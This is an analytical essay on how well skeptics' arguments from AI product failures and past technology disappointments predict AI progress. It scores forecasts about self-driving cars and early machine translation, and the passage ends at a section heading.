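# How well everyday product failures predict what AI will be able to do

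## What is the argument from product failures, and how can it be scored?

People have been predicting what artificial intelligence (AI) will be able to do, and by when, since the field began in the 1950s. Skeptics, who expect AI to achieve less or take longer, often base their predictions on the visible mistakes of today's AI products and on the long record of technologies that were promised but never delivered.

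The argument from product failure is that because a widely used AI product makes some mistake now, AI will not have some ability soon. The argument from past disappointments depends on a reference class, the set of past cases with which a forecaster groups the new one, and a base rate, how often the outcome occurred within that set. The economist Bryan Caplan combined the two arguments in one paragraph of *AI Bet!*, a January 2023 post announcing a wager on future exams. ChatGPT had just earned a D on his labor economics midterm, and he wrote that the base rate for new technologies "grossly overpromising and underdelivering is at least 95%".

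### Both arguments at their strongest

In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* (August 2026), the roboticist Rodney Brooks described a ride home through San Francisco in a driverless Waymo taxi. According to the app, the car would take him to his house, but it dropped him somewhere else, even though he had spent more than twenty minutes on the line with customer support. Brooks was making a point about how hard it is to run a service at scale, but many passengers would conclude that if the car can't get them to their own house, driverless cars are a long way off.

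A single mistake is weak evidence, since people make mistakes too. The argument is stronger when the task is easy, the error recurs, and the company has a strong commercial reason to fix it. If a well-funded firm leaves an embarrassing mistake in its main product for years, a fair guess is that its engineers don't know how to fix it. Brooks argues that unless people carefully restrict how they use an AI system, there is always a long tail of special cases that take decades to find and fix, and that fixing them is as hard as building general AI.

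*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) cites two earlier studies in which people judged a system less accurate after an error on an easy task than after an error on a hard one. This is a sound way to judge humans, because someone who cannot add is unlikely to manage calculus. It works for machines only to the extent that they find the same tasks easy. Firestone's *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020) notes that machines that approach human accuracy still fail in strange ways, and that such a failure may reflect a deep difference in ability or only a superficial one.

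The argument from past disappointments is that AI will probably fall short of its promises because many earlier technologies did. Someone who hears that household robots are five years away, for example, may doubt it because they remember hearing the same about flying cars. The argument's great strength is that it requires no technical knowledge. An outsider cannot inspect a laboratory demonstration, and the people best placed to explain it usually profit from enthusiasm, but anyone can check how many earlier promises were kept. Brooks's examples of disappointments are blockchain, the metaverse, IBM's Watson, molecular nanotechnology and the expert systems that were supposed to let companies lay off their specialists. Even if AI turns out to be one of the rare successes, Brooks's account suggests its effects could be slow, since the technologies that did reshape the world economy each took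 more than fifty years of continuous large-scale use to do it. Most of the disagreement over this argument is about which past cases AI should be compared with.

### From a failed product to a date

The argument from product failure sounds like one inference and contains three:

1. The product fails, so the best system fails.
2. The best system fails, so there is a barrier.
3. There is a barrier, so the ability will not arrive before some date.

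"The best system" here means the frontier system, the most capable AI system in existence at a given date, released or not. A product's mistake is good evidence about the frontier system when the product runs that system at full strength, or when all systems share the fault. It is poor evidence when the company is selling an older or cheaper model, or has limited the computation behind each answer to save money. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) asks evaluators to record the system's name, version, settings, tools and computing budget, which a screenshot of a silly answer seldom includes.

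The amount of computation alone can determine whether a model answers correctly. *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) describes an experimental language model that had to fill a gap in a sentence about someone making lamps from glow sticks in mason jars, who needed larger jars because the "____" were too big. The model favored "jars" after a few rounds of internal computation, but the same model favored "glow sticks", the correct answer, after more rounds. The amount of computation is one part of elicitation, which covers the prompts, tools and settings that people use to bring out what a model can do.

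Even if the frontier system fails, the cause may not be a barrier, which in this argument means something that more of the same engineering will not remove. A failed test can have more ordinary causes. Millière and Rathkopf use the term "auxiliary oversight" for the mistake of assuming that failure on a test of some ability always means the ability is missing. In one of their examples, an earlier study had found that people did better than language models on sentences with clauses nested inside clauses. The study had given the people instructions, training and feedback, but had given the models none of these. When the researcher Andrew Lampinen put a few examples into the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better.

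Language models solve letter puzzles (if ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?) about as well as people, but Lewis and Mitchell found that the models did worse when the puzzles used a shuffled alphabet, and concluded that they lack a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions, which the models did badly without a programming tool. The models may therefore be able to reason by analogy, but their unreliable counting is still a weakness. A failure is much stronger evidence of a barrier when it persists despite good prompts, tools and extra computation, and when a newer system fails the same questions as an older one. An explanation of why the method cannot work also strengthens the case.

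Even a proven limit on AI is weak evidence about when AI will be able to do a task. Theorists have shown that transformers, the networks behind current language models, cannot solve many step-by-step problems when they must answer at once, but engineers got around this by letting the models write out intermediate steps. To predict a date, a skeptic needs to estimate how fast people remove that kind of obstacle. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, offers a basis for such an estimate for self-driving cars. It contrasts them with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars took more than two decades because safety limited how quickly developers could build on each round of road experience. Exams don't have that constraint. In *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an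 A*, Caplan reported that GPT-4 got an A when a reader gave it his exam, about three months after an earlier model got a D on it.

All three inferences must also hold for the argument to work, so someone who gives each an 80% chance, assuming the one before it holds, should give the whole argument only a 51% chance. If one fails, the ability may still not be imminent, but this argument is no longer a reason to doubt that it is.

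Enthusiasts argue in a similar way when they see an impressive demonstration and predict a product by a certain year. Brooks has long complained that people hear of a machine performing one task and assume it has the general competence a human would need for that task. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) argues against both errors, since a single test can't prove that a system has an ability or that it lacks one.

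### Capability, reliability and deployment

Much of the disagreement arises because people use one word for three different things. Capability is what a system can do at least sometimes, under good conditions. Reliability is how often it succeeds in repeated use under ordinary conditions. Deployment is actual use by customers, in a stated place and at a stated scale.

*Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) uses a small example to distinguish capability from reliability. A model attempts ten tasks four times each. It first solves nine of them on every attempt and never solves the tenth. In one version of what happens when conditions get harder, the model still solves six tasks every time but can no longer solve the other four at all, so it has lost capability. In the other version, it solves the original nine on some attempts but no task on all four, so it has kept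 its capability and lost reliability. Both versions can produce 24 successes in 40 attempts, or 60%, so the average may not show which kind of loss occurred. A critic who tries each task once and a promoter who keeps the best of four attempts can therefore honestly give opposite accounts of the same model.

Progress in accuracy does not guarantee progress in reliability. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on every task in two collections, one of general office-style errands and one of simulated customer service. Accuracy rose considerably across those releases, but their reliability score rose only a little. That score mostly measures how consistent and predictable a model is, and a model that fails a task all five times gets full marks for consistency on that task. The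 small rise therefore does not mean that success rates stood still, and the result covers only two test collections. It does suggest that whether an agent is good enough depends on how it is used. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a good assistant when a person checks its work, but still be unacceptable on its own.

"Self-driving cars have arrived" can be true in one sense and false in another. It has long been true as a claim about capability, since Brooks recalls a 1987 talk that showed a car driving itself on a freeway outside Munich. As a claim about deployment, it is true of San Francisco, where Waymo had a license for about 4,000 vehicles by August 2026, but false of the United States as a whole, where that number is a tiny fraction of all cars.

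Reliability is harder to judge by watching the cars on the street, because people help them remotely. Waymo says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, but the cars also sent a surge of requests for human confirmation. The answers came late, and stationary cars blocked intersections. Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, argues that in 2018 people took "self-driving" to mean a family car that needed no human input beyond a destination, not a service with remote helpers. He grades such cases as "hemming and hawing". It is fairer to judge a prediction by what its words meant when the forecaster wrote them, and to note where a looser meaning would change the verdict.

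### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

Once a prediction names an event and a date, anyone can check it. If it also carries a probability, a whole set of predictions can yield a score. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the predicted events happen: of all the things a forecaster calls 80% likely, about 80% should occur. Discrimination is how well the forecaster gives higher probabilities to the events that happen than to those that do not. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability *p* and the outcome *o*, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

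Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σ (*p* − *o*)²

Here *N* is the number of predictions. A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. Someone who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25. The score depends on both calibration and discrimination.

If 5 of 100 much-hyped technologies deliver what their promoters promised, a forecaster who gives each one a 5% chance is perfectly calibrated. The squared error is 0.95², or 0.9025, for each of the five successes and 0.05², or 0.0025, for each of the 95 failures. These errors add up to 4.75, and dividing by 100 gives a Brier score of 0.0475. The score looks excellent even though the forecasts show no discrimination between successes and failures. The success does not get the higher probability in any of the 475 possible pairs of one success and one failure (5 × 95).

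| Forecaster | Brier score | Pairs with the success rated higher (of 475) |
|---|---|---|
| Says 5% every time | 0.0475 | 0 |
| Says 0% every time | 0.0500 | 0 |
| Says 90% every time | 0.7700 | 0 |
| Says 40% for ten technologies, of which four deliver, and 1% for the other ninety, of which one delivers | 0.0339 | 356 |

The forecaster who was enthusiastic about every product scores very badly. The one who picked out four of the five winners beats the one who repeated the base rate by less than 0.014. When the event is rare, nearly everyone who leans toward "no" gets a good score, so it is more useful to compare each forecaster with the base rate on the same questions. The selective forecaster's error is 29% smaller than the base rate's. A commenter on Caplan's post made the practical complaint that someone who always predicts "no" will miss every transformative technology until it is too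 obvious to ignore.

Base rates are still a useful starting point. A 5% chance is odds of 1 to 19, so evidence that is 19 times as common among technologies that deliver as among those that don't would raise the chance to 50%.

Most public predictions come without a probability, so the natural way to score them is by how many years they miss. If an ability arrives in 2030, an enthusiast who said "by 2025" and a skeptic who said "not before 2035" have each missed by five years. But a "not before" prediction, the form Brooks uses for many of the dated forecasts he grades every January, is less risky. A skeptic who says "not before 2025" is right whether the ability arrives in 2026, in 2090 or never, and deserves less credit than someone who named a narrow window and hit it.

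### Vague claims and famous quotations

The claims "AI will never really understand language" and "AI will change everything" have no date and no test, so no event can count against them. *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* describes a different wager, between Caplan and the co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. Caplan first sums up their disagreement in ordinary prose, with AI as one more technology that, like electricity, takes decades to work its magic. He then dismisses his own summary as "vague poetry". The bet itself has a stake of $5,000, a deadline at the end of 2044, a threshold in real gross world product and a judge, so it will be possible to say who won, though one can object that the judge is Caplan himself.

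The Knight First Amendment Institute essay points out that forecasters tend to avoid ambiguity by defining milestones in terms of narrow skills such as exam performance. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a question about "human-machine intelligence parity" depended on exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science. Forecasters gave it a 95% chance by 2040, but the essay considers this very weak evidence of whether AI will replace professional workers. A correct forecast on such a question earns credit only for that question.

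Famous quotations pose a different problem, because experts' doubts are more likely to be remembered when they prove wrong. Suppose a hundred experts each doubt a different invention, and ninety of them are right. The ten who were wrong are quoted in speeches and books about the folly of experts, while the other ninety are forgotten along with the inventions they doubted. Someone who reads only the quotations sees skeptics who were always wrong, even though 90% of them were right. Skeptics also make selective collections. Brooks reproduces a chart of twenty predictions about self-driving cars by major executives. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and by his grading none of those has come true. The chart is a good reminder of how strong the hype was, which is why Brooks shows it, but it can't be used to estimate how often executives' forecasts come true in general, because it would have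 left out cautious ones.

The best protection is a complete list of predictions, fixed before the outcomes are known. Brooks published his in January 2018 and has not changed their wording since, which is much better practice than that of most forecasters on either side. Even so, the author still chooses what goes on the list. Brooks nearly included a forecast of when Bitcoin, then trading above $12,000, would fall to $200, but dropped it because he knew too little about the market.

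## Who predicted the arrival of self-driving cars best?

Skeptics and enthusiasts have been predicting when self-driving cars would arrive for decades, and enough of the predicted dates have passed to compare the two sides. Driving is also an example in one of the best-known arguments that some everyday skills would be hard to automate.

### The left turn and the desert races

In *The New Division of Labor* (2004), the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane asked which work computers would take over. They argued that software handles a task well when people can state its rules, as they can for approving a mortgage. They gave driving as an example of a task whose rules are hard to state. A driver turning left across oncoming traffic has to judge gaps and speeds, watch for pedestrians and guess what other drivers will do, and can't fully explain how. Levy and Murnane found it hard to imagine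 anyone discovering a set of rules that could reproduce what the driver does.

The first big public test seemed to prove them right. In March 2004 DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, offered $1 million for a vehicle that could drive itself across about 140 miles of the Mojave Desert. No vehicle finished. The most successful, from Carnegie Mellon University, got stuck after a little over seven miles, even though the course had no traffic to turn across.

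A year and a half later, in October 2005, five vehicles completed a 132-mile desert course, and Stanford's car won. In November 2007 DARPA moved the contest to the streets of a closed air force base in California, where the vehicles had to obey traffic law among other moving cars, some with human drivers. Six vehicles finished. One qualifying round required left turns through gaps in oncoming traffic, so machines were making the turn in Levy and Murnane's example about three years after the book came out, though only on a closed course.

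Levy and Murnane were right that drivers can't write down what they do, but the 2007 cars didn't need the drivers' own rules. Lasers and radar measured the distance and speed of each oncoming car, and the software worked out whether the gap was long enough. Later systems learned much of the rest from recorded driving. Levy and Murnane were writing about what was difficult at the time and gave no date, so their error can't be measured in years.

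Google started its self-driving project, which later became Waymo, in 2009. According to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo launched its first driverless taxi service for the public in Phoenix in 2020. That was thirteen years after the race on the air force base, so anyone who watched the race and predicted driverless taxis within five years was right about the capability but expected deployment far too early.

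### What the executives and Elon Musk promised

Car and technology executives made many forecasts of that kind in the 2010s. Brooks reprints a chart with 20 of them, which come from a website he consulted in 2017. By his count, all 18 that were due by 2025 failed. His totals have changed over the years. *Predictions Scorecard, 2022 January 01* (Brooks, 2022) listed 23 predictions, 17 of which were due by 2021, and none had come true. One entry was a prediction that Audi would reach full autonomy by 2017.

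The count alone doesn't show how large the errors were. When Brooks graded the list in January 2026, a forecast for 2025 had only just expired, while the oldest forecasts were seven years overdue. Older promises missed by far more. At the 1939 World's Fair, General Motors (GM) promised autonomous vehicles by 1960, and it promised them again at the 1964 fair, according to the historian Peter Norton's book *Autonorama*, which Brooks cites.

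Elon Musk, the chief executive of Tesla, has repeatedly predicted when self-driving cars would arrive. In December 2015 he expected complete autonomy in about two years. In October 2016 he said that by the end of 2017 a Tesla would drive from Los Angeles to New York without anyone touching the controls. In February 2019 he said he was certain that Tesla's cars would be able to pick up their owners in a parking lot and take them to their destinations without intervention that year, adding, "That is not a question mark." They could not do so by the end of 2019, so if his certainty is counted as a probability of 100%, the forecast gets a Brier score of 1, the worst possible.

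Two months later Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020. Brooks and the investor Kai-Fu Lee agreed to eat every one that existed on December 31 of that year, but Tesla had none by that date.

Of 24 dated forecasts that Musk made about autonomy between September 2013 and July 2023, 22 failed outright. The other two were partly right. Tesla released its Autopilot driver assistance for highways in October 2015, and in November 2022 it opened its Full Self-Driving software to every North American customer who had paid for it, although drivers still had to supervise. The 22 failures aren't independent, because many repeat the same claim with a new date. In 2015 Musk thought full autonomy was two or three years away, and in 2023 he thought it would come within the year, although his earlier misses should have led him to predict a longer wait.

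In 2023, Tesla investors sued over Musk's statements about self-driving. A judge dismissed the case in September 2024, accepting the company's argument that the statements were "corporate puffery", or vague optimism, even though Musk had often given a deadline.

Musk's predictions have been more accurate when Tesla controlled the event and it was only a few months away. In January 2025 he said that a paid taxi service without supervision would open in Austin in June. It opened on June 22, though with a Tesla employee in the front passenger seat to watch the car. He also predicted that a car would drive itself from the factory to a customer by June 28, 2025, and one did. But in July 2025 he said Tesla's taxis would probably reach about half of the US population by the end of that year, and they reached far fewer people.

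### Brooks's 2018 table

Brooks published his own table on January 1, 2018, when most of the executives' deadlines were still ahead. Nearly all of its dates are predictions that something will not happen before a given year.

Four of Brooks's predictions concern ideas few companies pursued. He predicted that freeway lanes reserved for driverless cars would arrive no earlier than 2021, and lanes in which such cars communicate and travel close together no earlier than 2024. He expected garages where cars park themselves, and driverless package delivery in limited parts of a major city, no earlier than 2023. By his account, all four predictions held. As early as 2022, he doubted he deserved credit for the lanes and garages, since nobody was working on them. He had assumed companies would make the problem easier by changing roads and buildings, but they tried to replace the driver on ordinary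 streets.

Brooks's predictions about taxis are more informative, because several well-funded companies were trying to launch driverless taxis sooner than he expected. He predicted that the first driverless taxi service in a major US city would arrive no earlier than 2021, even with fixed pick-up points and limits on weather and time of day. He counts this as correct, but it was only narrowly so. In 2019 Waymo started a taxi service in Chandler, Arizona, with no human driver in the cars, and IIHS dates the public service in the Phoenix area to 2020. Brooks rejected Chandler because staff at the company's base were in constant contact with the cars, rescue vehicles sometimes brought a human driver, and there were very few rides. Chandler is also a suburb, while the prediction was about a major city. A judge who counts the Phoenix area as a major city would have to mark the prediction wrong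 by a year.

Brooks next predicted that such taxis would operate in 10 major US cities no earlier than 2025, and that the same cars would have human drivers at other times. Waymo was in five cities at the end of 2025, so the prediction about timing held. The dual use now looks like a bad guess, and Brooks thinks it is unlikely before 2050. Without that condition, this may be the most accurate prediction in the table. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* puts Waymo in 15 metropolitan areas in November 2026, so it must have reached its tenth city within about a year of Brooks's date.

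Brooks also predicted that the service would reach 50 of the 100 biggest US cities no earlier than 2028. In January 2026 he estimated that even if Waymo doubled its number of cities that year, it would have to increase that number fivefold in 2027 to prove him wrong. By mid-2026 he was confident enough to call the question settled, eighteen months early. He will probably be right, although the gap between 15 and 50 overstates how far Waymo has to go. One metropolitan area can contain several of the 100 biggest cities, as the Phoenix area does with Phoenix, Mesa and Chandler.

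Brooks's clear miss was his prediction that self-driving taxis would not pick people up and drop them off wherever they like, even within a restricted part of a city, before 2032. In January 2025 he wrote that Waymo had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this", eight years ahead of his date. He added that people were helping the cars remotely, and that Waymo was less flexible than a human driver about where it stopped. The miss could be as large as ten years if counted from 2022, when Waymo expanded to San Francisco according to IIHS.

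Brooks's other predictions about driverless cars are still unresolved. He expects driverless taxis on every street of Greenwich Village in New York and Cambridgeport in Massachusetts no earlier than 2035. He also expects a major city to ban parking and human drivers from a substantial area between 2027 and 2031, and most US cities to do this in most of their downtowns no earlier than 2045.

### Why no-earlier-than predictions are hard to get wrong

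A skeptic who predicts that an event will happen "no earlier than" a given year is wrong only if it happens before that year. An enthusiast who predicts that it will happen "by" that year is wrong only if it happens later, and the skeptic's prediction is then correct however long the delay. When either prediction is wrong, its error is the number of years between the predicted year and the year the event happens.

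Optimists and skeptics can both make their predictions safer by choosing a later or earlier date. In January 2018, "by 2100" and "no earlier than 2019" would both have carried almost no risk. A correct prediction therefore deserves more credit if informed people disagreed with it when it was made. Brooks took a real risk with "no earlier than 2021" because it contradicted a long list of executives. His "no earlier than 2045" for most of the country's downtowns contradicted far fewer people.

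Electric cars show that a prediction of this kind can be correct even when the forecaster was badly wrong about the pace. Brooks wrote in 2018 that they would reach 30% of US car sales no earlier than 2027, and people on Twitter called him a pessimist. The share was 10.5% in the third quarter of 2025, when buyers were rushing to claim an expiring tax credit, and below 8.5% for the year to that point. His prediction is almost certain to prove correct, yet he now says he was far too optimistic. In 2022 he had already introduced a pale blue color to mark predictions that were technically correct but whose events still hadn't happened years later.

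When a no-earlier-than prediction fails, the gap between the predicted and actual dates understates the error. Someone who says "no earlier than 2032" presumably thinks the most likely date is later than 2032, so Brooks's real expectation was off by more than eight years. Similarly, someone who says "by 2017" presumably expects the event a little sooner.

Seven of Brooks's predictions about driverless vehicles can now be judged, and by his own dates six were right and one was wrong. This record is less impressive than it looks, because three of the six were about lanes and garages that nobody was trying to build, and a fourth was about delivery vehicles. Of the three predictions about taxis, one was right, one is arguable and one was wrong by eight years.

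### What Cruise's collapse was evidence of

In driving, the best-known case for the argument from product failure came in 2023. Cruise, a GM subsidiary, was the first company to run a regular driverless taxi service in the center of a major US city, San Francisco. A human-driven car then hit a person, and a Cruise car dragged that person for tens of feet. According to Brooks, Cruise was not entirely open about its safety problems. GM suspended the service late that year and disbanded it in December 2024.

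The Los Angeles Times column *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (January 2024) said skeptics may have felt confounded when driverless taxis first appeared, then validated when the authorities ordered them off the streets. It quoted Brooks's warning that another AI winter, a collapse of interest and funding, might come soon.

The order to leave the streets applied only to Cruise. Waymo kept carrying passengers in San Francisco, and within a year it had the service that Brooks had expected no earlier than 2032. Anyone who concluded from the column that driverless taxis were many years away would have made the first mistake in the chain described earlier, mistaking one company's failed product for the best system available. Cruise's collapse was good evidence that Cruise was not ready, and some evidence that regulators would shut down a company that hid its problems. It was much weaker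 evidence about Waymo, which had different software and a different safety record.

It did bring one fact about the whole industry into the open, which is that these cars get help from people.

### Is a car with remote help driverless?

Brooks added his "hemming and hawing" grade in January 2025 for services that he thinks look driverless only because people help the cars. Cruise, Waymo and Amazon's Zoox have all relied on remote staff whom a car can contact when it can't handle a situation.

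Brooks describes an incident from November 2025 on the steep San Francisco street where he lives. A delivery truck was unloading a nine-foot pallet, and an empty Waymo tried to squeeze past. Three times, Brooks walked straight at the car until it backed up, and each time it came forward again. Finally it turned around and drove away. He infers that a person at the company had shown it where to go. He says a human driver would have understood at once that the truck wasn't going to move down the hill.

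The published figures on how often people step in are poor. According to Brooks, Cruise admitted that its staff intervened a few percent of the time. He writes that the companies don't advertise their rates, and that people believe the cars get help every few miles. The two figures are compatible, since a taxi averaging 12 miles an hour in city traffic takes 15 minutes to cover three miles, and one 20-second request in that time would take up about 2% of it. But the second figure is hearsay, and neither shows how Waymo's rate has changed as its fleet has grown.

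Defenders of the word "driverless" reply that answering a question is different from driving. SAE International, the engineering society that defines the standard levels of automation, distinguishes remote driving, in which a person steers and brakes from a distance, from remote assistance, in which a person advises and the car drives. IIHS accordingly describes Waymo's cars as Level 4, meaning that under certain conditions they do all the driving with no human supervision. Brooks partly agrees, saying that the remote worker gives high-level commands, which is different from putting one's hands back on the wheel.

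A strict reading of Brooks's standard is also impractical, because if one request in a thousand miles disqualifies a service, no company that keeps a support line can ever prove him wrong, however good its cars become.

Brooks's argument about money is harder to answer. Much of the appeal of a driverless taxi is that nobody has to pay a driver, but paying remote staff and workers on the street uses up some of that saving. Waymo, for example, pays gig workers around $20 through an app called Honk for jobs such as closing a door that a passenger left open. For this reason, Brooks treats the rate of human intervention as the key measure of whether the business will succeed. The rate therefore matters a lot for forecasting how fast the taxis will spread, but it doesn't determine whether they have arrived.

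Brooks's score depends partly on how his table is worded. Beside the 2032 line, he wrote in 2018 that this was what "Uber, Lyft, and conventional taxi services can do today". Judged by what a passenger gets, as that comparison suggests, he missed by about eight years. A year later he added, beside an earlier line in the table, that no human should be operating the car remotely. If that condition also applies to the 2032 prediction, it could still come true.

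Whichever meaning we pick also has to apply to the enthusiasts' predictions. If driverless taxis are allowed remote help, the promise of some service by 2020 came true in Phoenix. Otherwise, it is six years overdue. Promises of a fully autonomous car that people could buy and send anywhere have failed under either meaning. According to IIHS, cars that can drive in all conditions without human input, which SAE calls Level 5, do not yet exist.

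### The position in late 2026

Fortune reported in November 2026 that Waymo was giving more than half a million rides a week. The company had also kept its more modest promises. It added Austin and Atlanta in 2025, as it had said it would. For 2026 it announced five more cities, which would have brought the total to 10, and by November it was in 15 metropolitan areas.

Waymo's safety record is the strongest evidence that its cars work outside demonstrations. Through June 2026, they had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the estimated 3.77 for human drivers in the same places. It also reports 95% fewer crashes involving a serious injury or death.

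One of the largest differences between Waymo's cars and human drivers is in collisions between vehicles at intersections, the setting of Levy and Murnane's left turn. Waymo's cars were in 15 such crashes with injuries, while human drivers would have had about 404. The difference is smaller for crashes in which one car runs into the back of another. Waymo's cars were in 88 of these with injuries, while human drivers would have had 169.

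Waymo calculated these figures itself. It takes the figures for human drivers from police reports, adjusts for the roughly 32% of injury crashes that people never report, and weights them toward the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It doesn't adjust for unreported crashes in the serious category, which if anything makes human drivers look better. Deaths are too rare to compare with confidence even over this distance, since Americans have little more than one fatal crash per 100 million miles.

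IIHS did its own analysis of crashes from 2021 to 2024, removing duplicates and any crash too minor for an ordinary person to have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer with injuries, which is very close to the company's own figure. Waymo had 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix but only 35% fewer in San Francisco, and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. IIHS also warned that the national reporting system isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion. Other companies don't publish their driverless mileage, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates.

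Waymo's benchmark leaves out freeways, where its cars had safety incidents in November 2026. On November 5, three of them entered a closed construction zone on Highway 101 near Burlingame, California. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer had to swerve in front of it. On November 11, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from freeways, calling its operations there "an imminent hazard to public safety", according to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026). Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions, and it suspended freeway rides in its other markets too.

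This was Waymo's second halt of the year. Potter recounts that the company had paused freeway rides in May and then filed a recall that described more than a dozen cases of its cars entering closed work zones. In late November, Carscoops reported that Waymo had issued two safety recalls on the same day, one of which had no fix yet.

Waymo's failures in freeway construction zones are strong evidence by the standards set out earlier. People find the task easy, the error kept recurring after an official fix, and Waymo had a strong commercial reason to remove it. A skeptic can reasonably conclude that dependable freeway service will take longer than the company hoped. The evidence doesn't apply to Waymo's taxi service on city streets, which continued throughout.

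Zoox is much smaller. At the end of 2025 it was giving free rides in limited parts of Las Vegas and San Francisco, to people who had applied, in vehicles without a steering wheel.

Tesla's progress in 2026 did not match the predictions of either Musk or Brooks. In January Brooks wrote that Tesla was "not on a path to becoming a real service", and that the Cybercab, its planned taxi without a steering wheel, was years away from any realistic deployment. The Cybercab began carrying paying passengers in Austin in September. By November Tesla was running autonomous taxis in eight cities in Texas and Florida, and taxis with a supervisor on board in the San Francisco Bay Area. Its taxis had driven 3.3 million miles without a supervisor by October. This is little more than 1% of Waymo's total, so Brooks can still say that the service is not at scale, but his estimate for the Cybercab was poor, since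 it entered service eight months later.

Musk predicted in January that by the end of 2026 Tesla would have fully autonomous vehicles in dozens of major cities and in a quarter to half of the country. With less than a month to go, Tesla's eight cities are far short of that. He also expected millions of Teslas to be driving themselves in the second half of the year, but as of September the software Tesla sells to owners still required a driver to supervise it.

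### The predictions scored

Brooks was better at predicting how slowly driverless cars would spread, and he did so in 2018, when his view was unpopular. But he was much too pessimistic about how soon one company could offer a good taxi service in one difficult city. He expected at least eleven years between a taxi with fixed stops and one that goes almost anywhere, but Waymo needed about four. Waymo mapped and opened one city at a time and paid staff to deal with cases the software couldn't handle, which is expensive and limits how fast the service can grow. Executives and Musk were too optimistic because they treated a car that could drive itself some of the time as nearly finished. The most accurate predictions were Waymo's own plans for which cities it would open the next year, which were also the least ambitious.

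In the table, "too early" means that the predicted date came before the event, and "too late" means that it came after.

| Predictor | Claim | Predicted date | Outcome by early December 2026 | Error in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GM, 1939 | Autonomous vehicles | By 1960 | Waymo opened the first public driverless taxi service in 2020 | 60 too early |
| Levy and Murnane, 2004 | A left turn across traffic resists programming | None | Cars did it on a closed course in 2007 and in a public taxi service by 2020 | No date to score |
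| Audi | Full autonomy | By 2017 | Not achieved by January 2026 | At least 8 too early |
| Musk, December 2015 | Complete autonomy | About the end of 2017 | Tesla owners still have to supervise | Almost 9 too early so far |
| Musk, April 2019 | Over a million robotaxis | 2020 | Customers first rode without a supervisor in 2026, in far fewer cars | About 6 too early for the first rides; the million is still unmet |
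| Musk, January 2025 | Paid service without supervision in Austin | June 2025 | Opened that month with a supervisor, and ran without one in 2026 | 0 for the opening, about 1 too early for the rest |
| Brooks, 2018 | Restricted driverless taxi in a major US city | No earlier than 2021 | Public service in the Phoenix area in 2020 | 0, or 1 too late if Phoenix's suburbs count |
| Brooks, 2018 | Such taxis in 10 major US cities | No earlier than 2025 | Reached in 2026, but without the dual use he described | 0 |
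| Brooks, 2018 | Such taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | No earlier than 2028 | Waymo is in 15 metropolitan areas | Undecided, likely 0 |
| Brooks, 2018 | Driverless taxi with free choice of pick-up and drop-off | No earlier than 2032 | San Francisco, 2024, with remote help | 8 too late |
| Waymo, 2025 | Service in 10 US cities | During 2026 | 15 metropolitan areas by November | 0 |

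## Did translation mistakes show what machine translation could not do?

People have promised and doubted machine translation for almost as long as they have driverless cars. Translation mistakes are much easier to collect than driving mistakes, because anyone who knows two languages can type in a sentence and check the translation.

### The 1954 demonstration and the ALPAC report

In New York on January 7, 1954, IBM and Georgetown University demonstrated a computer that translated Russian into English. An operator who knew no Russian typed in a sentence, and the machine almost immediately printed "We transmit thoughts by means of speech." Plumb (1954) reported in *Russian is turned into English by a fast electronic translator*, on the front page of The New York Times, that the system had a vocabulary of 250 words and six rules of syntax. The test sentences used only those words. IBM planned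 to design a computer specifically for translation that should be ready in three to five years. The Georgetown scholars expected to finish the linguistic work by then.

IBM was a little more careful in its announcement, which the trade magazine CIO quotes. It admitted that nobody could yet put a Russian book in at one end and get an English one out at the other, but predicted that in "five, perhaps three years" the translation of several languages in important fields "may well be an accomplished fact". The press collection *Georgetown-IBM experiment* includes a headline from Toronto's Globe and Mail that left out the hedging: "Electronic translations possible in five years".

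Plumb correctly saw no foreseeable limit to the number of words the machine could store, but storage wasn't the main difficulty. A bigger dictionary contains more words with several meanings, and the machine could not choose the right meaning with only six rules. Even so, Hutchins (2004) writes in *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954* that this small experiment led people to expect high-quality automatic translation in the near future.

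In 1964 the US agencies that funded much of the research set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC). The committee concluded in its 1966 report that machine translation was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation. It saw "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation", and recommended spending on basic linguistics and on tools for human translators. American funding for machine translation almost disappeared for years.

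How wrong the optimists were depends on what counts as fulfilling their forecast. If a narrow but useful service counts, they were nearly 20 years too early, because the Canadian system METEO began translating weather forecasts from English into French in the late 1970s. If the translations had to be as good as a professional's, they were about 60 years too early. ALPAC's doubts proved correct for roughly a decade, though the loss of funding probably contributed to that.

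### "The box was in the pen"

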